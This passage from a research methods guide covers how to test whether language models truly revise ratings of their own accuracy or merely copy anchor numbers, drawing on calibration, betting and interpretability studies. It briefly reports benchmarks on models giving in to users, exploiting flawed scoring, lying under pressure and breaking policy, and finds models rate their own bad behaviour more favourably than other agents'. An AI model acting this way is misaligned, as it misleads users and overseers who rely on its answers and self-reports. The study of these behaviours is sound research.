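Chat models usually round their ratings to multiples of 5, so a reference value such as 63% makes exact copying easier to recognize. If a model that normally answers 60% or 65% answers 63%, it probably took the number from the prompt. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation* counted an answer as a match if it was within 0.75 percentage points of a figure in the problem. Some matches occur by chance, so the no-data runs should show how often the model gives a matching answer without having seen the number.

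Some answers will be missing because the model refuses or uses the wrong format. The researcher should set a rule for retries before starting, since repeating a run until the answer looks sensible would bias the result. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation* retried each failed run once and checked how the results would change if the missing answers had been as unfavorable as possible. In one test with 90 questions, making this assumption for a single question with a missing answer turned a significant effect into an uncertain one.

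## Testing whether the revision reaches predictions and decisions

When a model revises its belief about its accuracy, its forecasts and decisions should change along with its rating. Suppose again that a model rates its accuracy at 80%, sees a record of 12 correct answers out of 20, and revises its rating to 70%, the warranted figure. Carry-over is any effect of that revision on the model's other answers or decisions, and number copying by definition produces none.

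To test whether the revision carries over, a researcher can ask about the same quality on another scale, ask for predictions on individual tasks, give the model decisions in which failure has serious consequences, or tell it that the reference figures were wrong and ask again.

The first three tests work best in separate copies of the conversation. The researcher runs the conversation until the model has seen its record, then asks for a rating in one copy, a forecast in another and a bet in a third. If all three questions are in one conversation, the model can calculate its forecast from the 70% it has just written, and the agreement shows only that its answers are consistent. Like the ratings, the tests also need runs without data.

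### The same quality on another scale

If the model's accuracy rating falls from 80% to 70%, the number of errors it predicts in 50 questions should rise from 10 to 15. If it still predicts 10, the rating probably changed because of number copying or a scale shift. If it predicts 20, it has converted the 60% in the prompt into an error count.

With 40 questions, the warranted answer would be 12 errors. The number of correct answers in the record is also 12, so a model could answer correctly by copying that number.

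This test is the easiest to pass because it takes only arithmetic. A harder version also asks about related qualities. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues note that an anchor for the height of the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin changed people's estimates of its height but had much less influence on estimates of its width. Real evidence of poor accuracy in chemistry should slightly lower a model's estimate of its accuracy in biology, because the cause of the errors probably affects both subjects. It shouldn't change the model's rating of its own politeness. If that rating falls too, the model may be reacting to criticism in general.

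### Predictions for individual tasks

A researcher can also ask the model to predict its chance of success on each of many tasks and then have it attempt them. The predictions have the right level if their average matches the share of tasks the model solves. They have good discrimination if the model gives higher chances to the tasks it solves than to the tasks it fails.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen solved task received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failed task, with ties counting as half:

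$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|S|\,|F|}\sum_{i \in S}\sum_{j \in F}\left(\mathbf{1}[p_i > p_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[p_i = p_j]\right)$$

Here $S$ is the set of solved tasks, $F$ is the set of failed tasks, $p_i$ is the prediction for task $i$, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Suppose a model predicts its chance of success on five tasks. It gives 90%, 85% and 70% for the three it goes on to solve, and 80% and 60% for the two it fails. The solved task has the higher prediction in five of the six possible pairs of a solved and a failed task, so the AUROC is 0.83. The average prediction is 77%, although the model solved only 60% of the tasks. If the model lowers every prediction by 20 points, the average falls to 57%, close to the actual 60%, but the AUROC is still 0.83.

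A record that gives only an overall success rate should therefore change the overall level of the model's predictions. It doesn't show which tasks the model will fail, so an unchanged AUROC is no evidence against belief revision. A list of individual questions and results could also improve discrimination, for example if most of the errors were on questions about dates.

Individual predictions can also reveal copying. If a model predicts 60% for every task after seeing a 60% success rate, its average prediction is roughly right, but all its predictions are tied, so its AUROC drops to 0.5. A model that has revised its belief should mostly keep its ranking of the tasks. If the revision shifts the log-odds of every task by the same amount, a drop from 80% to 70% on a typical task corresponds to a drop from 95% to about 92% on an easy one and from 50% to about 37% on a hard one.

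In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) measured both level and discrimination in people and chatbots. Participants did a few practice items with feedback and predicted how many of the main items they would get right. They then answered those items without feedback and estimated how many they had got right. One task was to identify hand-drawn sketches, and another was to say whether a number, such as how many baseball players hit exactly one home run in 2024, was above or below a given value. The table shows average numbers of correct answers.

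| Task | Participant | Predicted before | Actual | Estimated after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sketches | People | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| 20 sketches | ChatGPT-4 | 13.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 |
| 20 sketches | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 |
| 22 trivia questions | People | 11.2 | 11.5 | 9.7 |
| 22 trivia questions | ChatGPT-4o | 17.1 | 13.8 | 17.2 |
| 22 trivia questions | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.8 | 9.8 | 16.5 |
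| 22 trivia questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1 | 16.2 | 15.1 |
| 22 trivia questions | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14.8 | 13.2 | 13.7 |

Gemini recognized about one sketch in 20 and then raised its estimate from 10 to 14. Both estimates were far too high, but its confidence in individual guesses distinguished correct from incorrect ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.74 compared with 0.79 for people. Gemini's AUROC rests on only about 28 correct guesses out of 600.

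Some models adjusted their estimates afterwards, although *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a Carnegie Mellon University news article by Bittel, reports that only the humans seemed able to do so. Claude 3.5 Haiku lowered its estimate toward its real score on these trivia questions, and again in a further study with 30 questions about a university. Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised an estimate that had been too low.

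These findings suggest that poor performance often does little to lower a model's estimate if nobody tells it how it did. A model's own record will therefore often give it information that it could not get from doing the task. The findings don't show that models ignore measured results, because the main rounds gave no feedback.

### Learning from a record of its own behaviour

*Strangers to Themselves* tested whether models can use a record of their own behaviour to predict what they will do in situations the record doesn't cover. Its nine evaluations included tests of whether models abandon a correct answer when a user disagrees, exploit a flawed scoring rule, lie under pressure, or break a company's policy while using tools. Six of the twelve entries were small to mid-size models, and the other six were three frontier models, each run with and without reasoning.

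Each evaluation has several conditions. In the test of whether models give in to users, each condition is an academic subject, and the measured rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer in that subject. The researchers asked each model to predict its rate in every condition and correlated the predictions with the measured rates. Like AUROC, this correlation measures discrimination. It doesn't change if every prediction is too low by the same amount. A model that gives the same number for every condition scores zero, so copying an average from the record would not help.

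| Information | Who answered, and about whom | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | An outside analyst, about the model | 0.28 |
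| The exact test questions | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | Other models, about themselves | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | Nobody (a simple average) | 0.53 |

The rise from 0.04 to 0.19 counts as carry-over, because the models used some of their measured rates to predict others. But 0.19 is low. In the median case, predictions based on the model's history reached 23% of the highest correlation possible given the noise in the measurements.

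The outside analyst, another language model called Claude Sonnet 4, did better with the same history, but perhaps only because it is better at reading such records. To rule this out, the researchers had six models read their own and one another's histories on five evaluations and predict the results of the model each history came from. The average correlation between predictions and results was 0.24 when a model read its own history and 0.25 when it read another model's, so the useful information was in the record and the models had no special insight into themselves to add.

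A model that revises its rating after reading its own record can still be revising a belief, since Bayes' rule applies to that record as it does to any other evidence. But the record alone could produce an accurate revised rating, so accuracy doesn't prove self-knowledge. A researcher can test for self-knowledge by giving the same record to a second model and asking it to predict the first model's results. If the first model predicts its own results no better than the second does, its revision probably came from the record alone.

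The questions about AI agents in general serve as a control for self-knowledge. Models shown the exact test questions predicted their own behaviour about as well when they answered for "capable AI agents in general" as when they answered for themselves. On the four evaluations where the researchers could compare them, frontier models' plain self-reports were not detectably better than smaller models', although the uncertainty was too large to rule out a small improvement.

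Models did give different estimates when asked about themselves rather than about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate means bad behaviour, they put their own rate 15 percentage points lower on average, or 9 points lower when they saw the exact questions. For accuracy on knowledge questions, where a high rate is flattering, they put their own rate 7 points higher. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than the comparisons they had planned.

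Part of this flattering shift may come from how models interpret the question. A model often answers a question about what it would do with a policy, such as "I would not", but answers a question about agents in general with an estimated frequency. In a follow-up comparing the six smaller models' answers about the same test item, the model gave exactly 0 for itself and a higher figure for AI agents in general in 27% of cases, while the reverse happened in 3%.

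Suppose a model says it gives in to users 0% of the time, sees a measured rate of 12%, and revises its rating to 10%. It may have learned something about itself, or it may have only now understood that the researcher wants a frequency. To find out, the researcher can ask the model to estimate the rate for AI agents in general, both before and after showing it the measured rate. If it gave 10% for agents in general from the start, it may only have stopped rating itself more favorably than other agents.

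### When the record changes the behaviour

Training can put a model's record into its weights instead of its prompt. *Strangers to Themselves* also reports training four models to predict their own measured answers, using groups of questions such as "Out of 100 questions like these, in how many would you answer Yes?", and then testing them on new categories of questions.

All four models became better at predicting their own tendency to answer yes, but the training also changed that tendency. After training, the predictions of one model, Qwen2.5-72B, correlated at 0.95 with its behaviour before training and 0.85 with its behaviour afterwards, so it had partly learned to predict how it used to behave.

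A model can also learn to answer one kind of question about itself while barely improving at another. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models to predict features of their next response, such as its second word. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on new prompts rose from 46% to 74%, but the correlation between its general self-reports and its behaviour rose only from 0.18 to 0.19.

Behaviour can change without any training if the model sees its earlier answers. Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025), in *B-score*, asked eight models the same multiple-choice question 30 times in separate conversations, and 30 times in one conversation where the previous answers remained visible. For each answer $a$, they calculated

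$$B(a) = P_{\text{single}}(a) - P_{\text{multi}}(a)$$

where $P_{\text{single}}$ is how often the model gave the answer in separate conversations and $P_{\text{multi}}$ is how often it gave it in the continuous one. A high score means that the model chooses an answer less often when it can see its earlier choices.

When GPT-4o was asked for a random digit, it chose 7 about 70% of the time in separate conversations but chose each digit about equally often in the continuous conversation. Across all questions that asked for a random choice, the share of its most common answer fell from 77% to 29%. The share fell only from 89% to 68% on questions about preferences, and it hardly changed on easy factual questions. Vo and colleagues conclude that the score helps distinguish a real preference from a bias. But a model that keeps naming the same favourite may just be staying consistent with its earlier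 answers.

These results show that a model can use a list of its past answers to change what it does next, even with no statistic to copy. They don't show that GPT-4o learned that it has a bias toward 7. It could spread its answers evenly just by avoiding digits it had already used, and nothing suggests that it would favor 7 any less in a new conversation.

In self-rating experiments, the record can therefore go out of date as soon as the model reads it. Suppose we tell a model that it chose 7 in 70% of cases and ask how often it will choose 7 in the next 30 trials. If those trials are in the same conversation, 10% may be an accurate prediction, and a researcher who compared it with the old 70% would wrongly conclude that the model had ignored the data. The researcher has to measure the behaviour again under the conditions the prediction covers.

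### Decisions where failure is costly

A decision can show a change in belief even if the model's stated number barely moves. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of work contracts. Each contract paid $1 for a correct Python program and charged $1 for an incorrect one. The model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined the contract. If it accepted, it wrote the program and learned whether it had passed the tests. Earlier contracts and results stayed in the conversation.

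The researchers wanted every contract to have a 50% chance of success for every model, so they used 271 tasks that all the models solved and 193 that all of them failed. They replaced some tasks for two models released later. Nine contracts allow $2^9 = 512$ different sequences of solvable and unsolvable tasks, and the experiment used each sequence once. On average, a model that accepted every contract would make no profit, while one that perfectly predicted its success would earn 50 cents per contract.

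Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted far fewer contracts as it gained experience, and by the fifth it was accepting about half. Its average stated chance of success fell only somewhat, and its AUROC did not improve. GPT-4.1 had the same sequences but hardly changed its stated chances or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. Across the other models, acceptance rates also tended to fall more than stated chances. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 ended up with much higher profits, mostly because they took fewer contracts, not because they got better at predicting which tasks they could solve.

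Declining more contracts raises profit as long as the model distinguishes successes from failures better than chance. Suppose a model declines the half of the contracts that it considers riskiest and succeeds on 65% of the rest. It earns 0.5 × (0.65 − 0.35) = $0.15 per contract offered, compared with nothing if it accepts them all.

A small change in a model's stated chance of success can also cause a large change in its decisions. Barkan and colleagues could predict most decisions by assuming that a model accepts if its stated chance is above a threshold, which may depend on its profit so far. They found that every model was risk-averse, requiring a chance above 50%. If a model accepts at 75% or more and most of its predictions lie between 75% and 80%, lowering every prediction by five points turns most acceptances into refusals.

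A researcher who looked only at the ratings might have concluded that Sonnet learned little from its failures. Ratings alone can hide a revision that matters in practice or suggest one that did not happen.

Barkan and colleagues say all the models were still overconfident at the end, because their average stated chances remained above 50%. But a model sees at most eight results before the ninth contract, so Bayes' rule might not require it to go as low as 50%. If it starts at 80%, holds that estimate as firmly as if it had seen 20 trials, and then succeeds on four of eight contracts, Bayes' rule gives 20/28, or 71%.

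Some of the drop in acceptances may be compliance with the prompt. It included a statement that accepting a contract and failing "indicates that you were overconfident and should be more judicious", and a reminder of the model's past results before every new contract. Since the sequences cover every order of solvable and unsolvable tasks, a researcher could compare models that began with several successes to models that began with several failures. If acceptances fall equally in both groups, the instruction is the more likely cause.

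The close match between stated chances and decisions is also weaker evidence than it seems. The model gave its decision immediately after its stated chance, in the same response, so it could have based the decision on that number. If a model accepts nearly every contract, even a threshold of zero predicts nearly all its decisions.

A model may also accept fewer contracts because it has become more cautious, even if it still thinks it is just as likely to succeed. A researcher can test this by offering a gamble with stated odds, such as an 80% chance of winning $1 and a 20% chance of losing $1, before and after the model sees its record. If the model accepts the gamble before and refuses it afterwards, it has become more cautious.

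The stakes must suit the size of the revision. If success pays $1 and failure costs $L$, a model that isn't risk-averse should accept when its chance of success $p$ satisfies

$$p > \frac{L}{1 + L}$$

With a penalty of $1, the threshold is 50%, so a model that revises its rating from 80% to 70% should accept both before and after. With a penalty of $3, the threshold is 75%. The expected profit is then 20 cents at 80% and −20 cents at 70%, so the same revision should reverse the decision. Offering several penalties shows where the model switches from accepting to refusing, which gives an estimate of its belief that doesn't depend on a stated percentage.

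Barkan and colleagues also followed models through long software tasks, asking them after every step to estimate their chance of success. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten entries, became substantially less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better than the others. The contracts experiment needed reasoning switched off because a model could otherwise have solved the task before estimating its chances.

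### Anchors can change decisions too

Even an arbitrary number can affect people's behaviour. The psychologists Daniel Cervone and Philip Peake reported in 1986 that people who had seen a high number had higher self-efficacy (belief in what they could do) than people who had seen a low one. They predicted that they would solve more problems, and they persisted longer at the task.

A drop in accepted contracts doesn't rule out anchoring, so the researcher should repeat the decision test with decoy values. If a statement such as "This batch contains 60% of the survey" makes the model decline as many contracts as a 60% success rate does, the model is responding to the number rather than the evidence.

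Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues calculate how strongly an anchored belief affects a decision, and the same calculation can compare a record with a decoy. With one group that sees a high number and one that sees a low number, it comes down to a ratio:

$$\beta = \frac{\text{difference in decisions}}{\text{difference in stated beliefs}}$$

Suppose a model rates itself at 80% and accepts 75% of contracts after a good record, but rates itself at 60% and accepts 45% after a poor one. Its acceptance rate then changes by 30/20 = 1.5 points for each one-point change in the rating. If high and low decoys move the rating by 4 points, the acceptance rate should move by about 6 points if the decoys change the underlying belief, and not at all if they change only the stated number.

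This calculation assumes that the number affects decisions only through the belief. Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues consider this highly plausible for anchors, because an anchor is uninformative and has no source that people might trust or distrust. The assumption is less certain for a poor record, which might also make a model more cautious. The ratio also becomes unreliable if the decoys barely move the rating, because a small error in the denominator can then change the result greatly.

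Experiments suggest that anchors influence people even when they judge something they have just done. In one experiment, people solved 22 easy arithmetic problems, and the analysis included only those who got all of them right. Some first considered whether they had solved more or fewer than 11 problems, and their estimates averaged 16.5. Others considered 33, and their estimates averaged 29.2, which gives an anchoring index of about 0.58, calculated from the means. Even with the absurd anchors −128 and 172, the average estimates were 19.7 and 24.1, respectively.

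Another experiment compared people who solved 18 mazes with people who watched them do it. Both groups then estimated how many mazes the solver had completed, after considering either 9 or 27. The solvers were no more resistant to these anchors than the observers. We therefore can't assume that a language model will resist a decoy value just because its own answers are in the conversation. The same comparison is easy to run on models by showing one its own answers, showing another those same answers, and giving both the same decoy.

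### Withdrawing the figures

A belief that rests on evidence should change back if the evidence turns out to be wrong. In a 1975 experiment, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked people to distinguish real suicide notes from fake ones. The researchers told participants that they had done very well, fairly well or very badly, regardless of their performance, and later explained that this feedback was false. Even after this explanation, participants who had received better feedback gave higher estimates of how many notes they had classified correctly.

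To run this test on a language model, a researcher shows it a record, then says the record was wrong and asks for another rating. A model that rated itself at 80% before seeing the record should return to about 80%. The researcher has to withdraw the record by saying so in the conversation. If the researcher instead deletes the record and everything after it, the model has no trace of the figures and its return to 80% is trivial.

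A coin toss lets the researcher do this without deception. Before showing the figures, the researcher explains that they are either the model's real record or randomly generated, with equal probability. If the figures are 12 out of 20, the warranted rating is about 75%, halfway between 80% and the 70% that would be warranted if the record were known to be genuine. The researcher then reveals the result. The rating should fall to 70% if the record is genuine and return to 80% if the figures are random. Testing both outcomes also shows whether the model simply raises its rating whenever it is corrected.

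Varying the reference figures between runs shows how much influence they keep after they are withdrawn. Suppose some runs show the model 8 out of 20 and others 16 out of 20, and the researcher then reveals that the figures were random. If the model's average ratings are then 76% and 80%, the 40-point difference between the figures still produces a 4-point difference in the ratings, or 10% of the original gap. If the model has fully discarded the figures, the difference should be zero.

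Any revised rating the model gave before the withdrawal stays in the conversation and could itself act as an anchor. In some runs, the experimenter should therefore withdraw the figures before asking for any revised rating. If the remaining effect is much smaller in those runs, the model in the other runs was probably holding on to its own earlier answer rather than to the discredited record.

A model could return fully to 80% without revising its belief, either by copying its first rating from earlier in the conversation or by complying with the correction, which suggests that the rating should change. An incomplete return may be justified rather than biased. While considering a low score, the model may have noticed that the questions were harder than it had first thought, and this remains a good reason for a lower rating after the score is withdrawn. Similarly, one explanation of the suicide-note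 results is that people thought of reasons for their supposed success or failure and still believed those reasons after the correction.

The other carry-over tests also apply after the withdrawal. The model should again expect 10 errors in 50 questions and accept contracts with a $3 penalty. If its rating returns to 80% but it still declines those contracts, the correction has not carried over to its decisions.

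## Asking the model why it changed, and looking inside it

When a model lowers its accuracy rating from 80% to 70% after seeing a record of 12 correct answers out of 20, a researcher can ask it why. If the developer has released the model's weights, the researcher can also examine the calculations inside the network. Both methods have limits, although they seem more direct than inferring the cause from forecasts and bets. Models often misjudge what influenced their answers, and internal evidence is hard to interpret because information from the record has to reach the answer whether the model copies the number or weighs it properly.

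### What could have changed the answer, and what did

*The Self-Report Inversion* (2026) gave 30 estimation problems to two Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. A typical prompt mentioned that some sources put the population of Senegal at 54 million, about three times the true figure, and asked for an estimate. The models also had to list what in the prompt had influenced them, either just before or just after giving the estimate.

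The wording of this request mattered a lot. When asked to list anything that *could* bias the estimate, the models named the anchor in 100% of trials if the list came before the estimate and 99% if it came after. Yet the anchor moved the median estimate by at least 15% in only 8 of the 60 combinations of model and problem. Naming the anchor was still reasonable, since a misleading figure could bias anyone, but it required no self-knowledge.

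A control experiment replaced the misleading figure with the sentence "Survey item 47 of 50." The models named this sentence as a possible bias in 24% of trials when the list came first and 32% when the estimate came first. So they didn't list every number they saw, and they mostly distinguished a claim about the answer from an item number. Another reader could make this distinction equally well from the prompt.

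The models were then asked to list only things that *actually changed* the estimate, compared with what they would have answered otherwise. They now named the misleading figure in 9% of trials when the list came first and 5% when the estimate came first.

These reports contained some information. In 24 of the 360 trials, the estimate was at least 15% closer to the anchor than the model's usual estimate without one, and the models named the anchor in 10 of those trials (42%). They also named it in 15 of the other 336 (4%). So when the models said the anchor had changed their answer, they were right 10 times out of 25, and they missed 14 of the 24 trials in which the estimate had moved. Some of these movements may have been due to chance, because the models ran at a temperature of 1.

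The usefulness of such a report depends on how often answers move. Suppose the same rates held in a self-rating experiment where the reference value moved half of the ratings. A model that said the value had changed its rating would be right about 90% of the time. But the rating would have moved in 38% of the runs where the model didn't mention the value, so the omission would be weak evidence that the value had no effect.

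In seven of the eight affected combinations, the model's median answer was exactly the anchor. The models seem to have accepted the cited figure as the answer rather than adjusting their own estimate toward it. This is a problem for self-rating experiments because the prompt also presents a reference value as information, and a model that adopts it may not treat it as an influence. In the remaining combination, a problem about Bitcoin's energy use, the model named the anchor in three of six trials, but six trials are too few to establish a difference.

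The evidence is also thin because it comes from one small study of two models from one company, and the reviewers who approved the paper were AI agents. The apparent self-knowledge also depends on a strict scoring rule, which counted only statements that the anchor had changed the estimate. Under a looser rule that also counted statements that the anchor could have changed it, the models named the anchor slightly more often where it had no effect. With the list first, the rates in a sample of 60 answers were 79% for unaffected combinations and 63% for affected ones. The large difference between the two wordings is therefore a firmer result than the 42%.

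Asking the models to list what influenced them also changed their estimates. The average shift toward the anchor was about 10% without this request, 5% when the list came before the estimate, and 4% when it came after. In both orders, the request was in the prompt before the models answered, which may have made them more careful. In a self-rating experiment, it is better to ask for the explanation only after the model has given its revised rating, so that the question can't affect the rating.

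Even a correct explanation may not distinguish a model that weighed its record from one that copied the 60%, because both could truthfully say that the record changed their rating. It is more useful to ask the model how its rating would have differed if the record had been different, because the researcher can check the answer.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, built a benchmark around questions of this kind. In one task, a model sees two versions of a prompt and predicts whether its answer would differ between them. They then run both versions several times and compare the prediction with what the model does.

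Even strong models fail to predict their own answers in simple cases. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both correctly answered 623 to a school arithmetic problem. After the researchers inserted a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in 9 of 10 trials and Gemini in all 10, but both models predicted that the statement wouldn't change their answer.

A raw success rate can make such predictions look better than they are. If edits change a model's answer in only 5% of cases, it can score 95% by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a simple rule that knows only the overall pattern of the model's behaviour:

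$$\text{skill} = s - b$$

Here $s$ is the model's score and $b$ is the score of the simple rule, both between 0 and 1. Across nine tasks, the best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average skill of 0.147. Even a perfect model would have a skill of only $1 - b$, rather than the nominal maximum of 1, so 0.147 is less poor than it looks. It shows that the model's answers contained some information about its behaviour in particular cases.

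One of the errors resembles what happened with the "could bias" wording. Claude Opus 4.7 had to say how many hours two people would need to finish a puzzle. The correct answer was 1, but the prompt also told the model to give a smaller number than it calculated. It ignored this instruction and answered 1 in all five trials. Zeng and colleagues then asked which part of the prompt would change the answer most if they removed it. The model picked the instruction, which was the part that looked most like an attempt to influence it. Removing the instruction changed nothing, but removing the request for an answer in hours changed every answer, usually to 60.

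A model could make the same mistake in a self-rating experiment. A reference value directly above the rating question is the most conspicuous influence in the prompt, so the model's explanation may attribute a changed rating to it even if the rating changed because the question was asked a second time.

Encouraging a model to think about its own behaviour may not help. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) asked models to edit a case so that their answer would change, for example by altering the details of a house until they would price it on the other side of $1.5 million. Telling a model to first imagine seeing the edited case in a new conversation made little difference to the overall results, and the predictions in its reasoning were often wrong.

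The prompt can also shape what a model says about itself. In *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, Konrad altered the internal activity of three open models and asked them counterfactual questions about affect-like states. When the prompt included example answers that belonged to a different alteration, the models' reports moved toward those examples. A model may therefore repeat a sample explanation that a researcher included to show the desired format.

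Training can improve these predictions. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used an automated investigator to find unexpected behaviour, suggest causes and test them by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 trials. When the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30. The researchers then trained two models, each on the results of such experiments on its own behaviour. Both became much better at predicting the effects of new edits, including whether removing a hint would change their answer.

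This improvement doesn't seem to come from introspection. Claude Opus 4.8, which saw only the transcripts, predicted the trained models' behaviour about as well as they did. Karvonen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about themselves and about each other, and each model predicted the other as well as that model predicted itself. Zeng and colleagues got mixed results from a similar comparison. Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, but self-prediction had an advantage in another pair of models.

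It makes sense to treat a model's explanation for changing its self-rating as a hypothesis and test it. If the explanation for lowering the rating only to 70% is that 20 questions is a small sample, the rating should fall further when the record covers 200. If it stays at 70%, the explanation was wrong, even if it sounded sensible.

### Following a number through the network

A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers, its activations. Components called attention heads move information between tokens, and others, called feed-forward networks, transform it at each position. Activation patching tests which activations matter by copying them from one run of the model into another:

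1. Run the model on the original prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it again with part of the prompt damaged or replaced, so that the output changes.
3. Repeat the second run, but put one saved activation back in its original place.
4. Measure how far the output returns to the original.

If restoring an activation brings back much of the original output, that activation carried information the model needed. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* applied this method to Llama 3.1 8B on ten questions that had shown anchoring. Random noise obscured the number, the words "higher" and "lower", and the subject of the question. The measure of recovery was

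$$\Delta D = D_{KL}(P_{\text{original}} \parallel P_{\text{damaged}}) - D_{KL}(P_{\text{original}} \parallel P_{\text{restored}})$$

where each $P$ is the model's probability distribution for the next token and $D_{KL}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ. A large positive value means that the restored activation brought the output much closer to the original.

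Activations at the anchor's position mattered only before the middle layers, and no more than those at the subject of the question. The paper concludes that anchoring is a shallow effect. Another explanation is that attention heads had already moved the information elsewhere by the middle layers. Restoring activations at the anchor's position would then have no effect, even though the anchor was still influencing the answer. The noise also obscured the subject of the question, so the experiment measures how much each position contributed to the output rather than what changes when a low anchor replaces a high one. The experiment used ten questions and one model, which is too little to establish where anchoring generally happens.

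Patching activations one at a time is slow, because even a small model has a huge number of connections between components. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. It takes the change in an activation between two prompts and multiplies it by the sensitivity of the output to that activation:

$$\text{estimated effect} \approx (a_{\text{anchor}} - a_{\text{control}}) \times \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

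$a$ is the activation and $m$ is the output being measured. If $a$ rises by 0.5 when the anchor appears, and $m$ falls by 0.4 for each unit that $a$ rises, the estimated effect is −0.2. This is an approximation, because the sensitivity of $m$ to $a$ may change as $a$ changes. A refined version averages the sensitivity over several steps between the two prompts.

*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* used attribution patching on 100 multiple-choice questions, with slot-machine numbers as decoys, as in Owusu and Feldman's experiments. The control prompts replaced the number with a string of X's that took up the same number of tokens. The output of interest was

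$$m = \operatorname{logit}(\text{correct option}) - \operatorname{logit}(\text{anchor option})$$

where "logit" means the network's raw score for an option. A drop in $m$ means that the slot machine's number has become more competitive with the correct answer, which happened on average in all four models.

The effects are only estimates, so the highest-ranked connections were then tested directly. The test kept those connections as they were in the control prompt, replaced everything else with activations from the anchor prompt, and measured how much of the original $m$ remained. On a scale where 1 means full recovery with very few parts, sets of connections scored 0.92 to 0.97, while sets of whole components scored 0.60 to 0.71. Anchoring therefore seems to depend on particular routes between components, and there may be no single "anchoring component" to switch off.

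Low and high anchors mostly acted through the same routes. About two thirds of the top 5% of connections were the same for both, and the connections found with one kind of anchor worked almost as well for the other. But influential connections started in the middle and later layers of the Qwen models and earlier in the Llama models. Training a model to follow instructions also changed which connections mattered most. With a low anchor, the top 5% from the original Qwen model recovered 92% of the effect in that model, while the top 5% from its instruction-tuned version recovered only 29%. Researchers therefore can't assume that a route found in one model will be the same in the next version.

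Banzhaf attribution, a method from the theory of voting, works on the prompt instead of the network. It divides the prompt into fields, tries every combination of them, and averages the difference that one field makes:

$$\beta_{\text{anchor}} = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S} \left[v(S \cup \{\text{anchor}\}) - v(S)\right]$$

In this formula, $n$ is the number of fields, $S$ runs over all combinations of the other fields, and $v$ is the log-probability of a given answer. *Anchors in the Machine* used four fields: an opening scene, a question about whether the answer was higher or lower, the request for an estimate, and the number itself. The four fields give 16 possible prompts, few enough to run them all. The calculation covered every answer from 0% to 100%.

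In six small, older models, a higher number usually raised the expected answer, but the number's average contribution to the log-probabilities didn't always rise with it. In GPT-Neo 125M, the two often moved in opposite directions. They can move differently because a number that makes all 101 answers twice as likely has a large average contribution, but doesn't change the answers' relative probabilities or the expected answer. For self-ratings, it would be better to let $v$ be the expected rating, so that the result is in percentage points.

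The fields could then be the success rate, the number of questions, the source of the record and the model's first rating. If the number of questions has no effect in any combination of fields, the model isn't using the sample size. Because Banzhaf attribution only compares prompts and outputs, it works without access to the model's activations, but it can't show how the network produces the effect.

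### Why a path from the number to the answer is not enough

Suppose a researcher finds a set of connections that carries the 60% from the prompt to the revised rating. This shows that the number affected the rating, but not whether the model copied it or learned from it. A model that follows Bayes' rule also needs such a path, because it has to read the 60%, combine it with the sample size and its first rating, and pass the result to the answer.

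Comparing relevant numbers with decoys would be more informative. One pair of prompts could give the model's own record as 60% or 80%. A second pair could use the same two figures as decoys, such as the percentage of the survey in the current batch. The researcher would find the connections that carry the effect in each pair, then test whether the connections found with the decoys can reproduce the effect of the record.

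If the connections that carry an irrelevant number's effect also reproduce nearly all of the effect of the model's accuracy record, the model is probably treating its record like any other number. If the record's effect also depends on connections from the words that identify its source and sample size, the model is using the information that makes the number evidence. Some overlap is inevitable because the model has to read the digits in both cases. The two prompts should also be worded as similarly as possible, or the extra connections may only reflect the difference between a sentence about accuracy and one about batches.

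Activation patching allows a more specific test. The researcher runs a prompt with a record of 60% on 20 questions and replaces the activations for "20" with those from a prompt that contains "200" instead. The rating should then fall from 70% to about 62% if the model weighs its record, and stay at 60% if it copies the figure. Making the same change to an irrelevant count elsewhere in the prompt should have no effect.

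None of the three studies made this comparison. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways* used only slot-machine numbers, and its control removed the number. The models might therefore use the routes it found for any number in a prompt, including useful ones. The comparison also requires a decoy that changes the model's rating. Otherwise there is no decoy path to compare, although the lack of a response is some evidence against anchoring.

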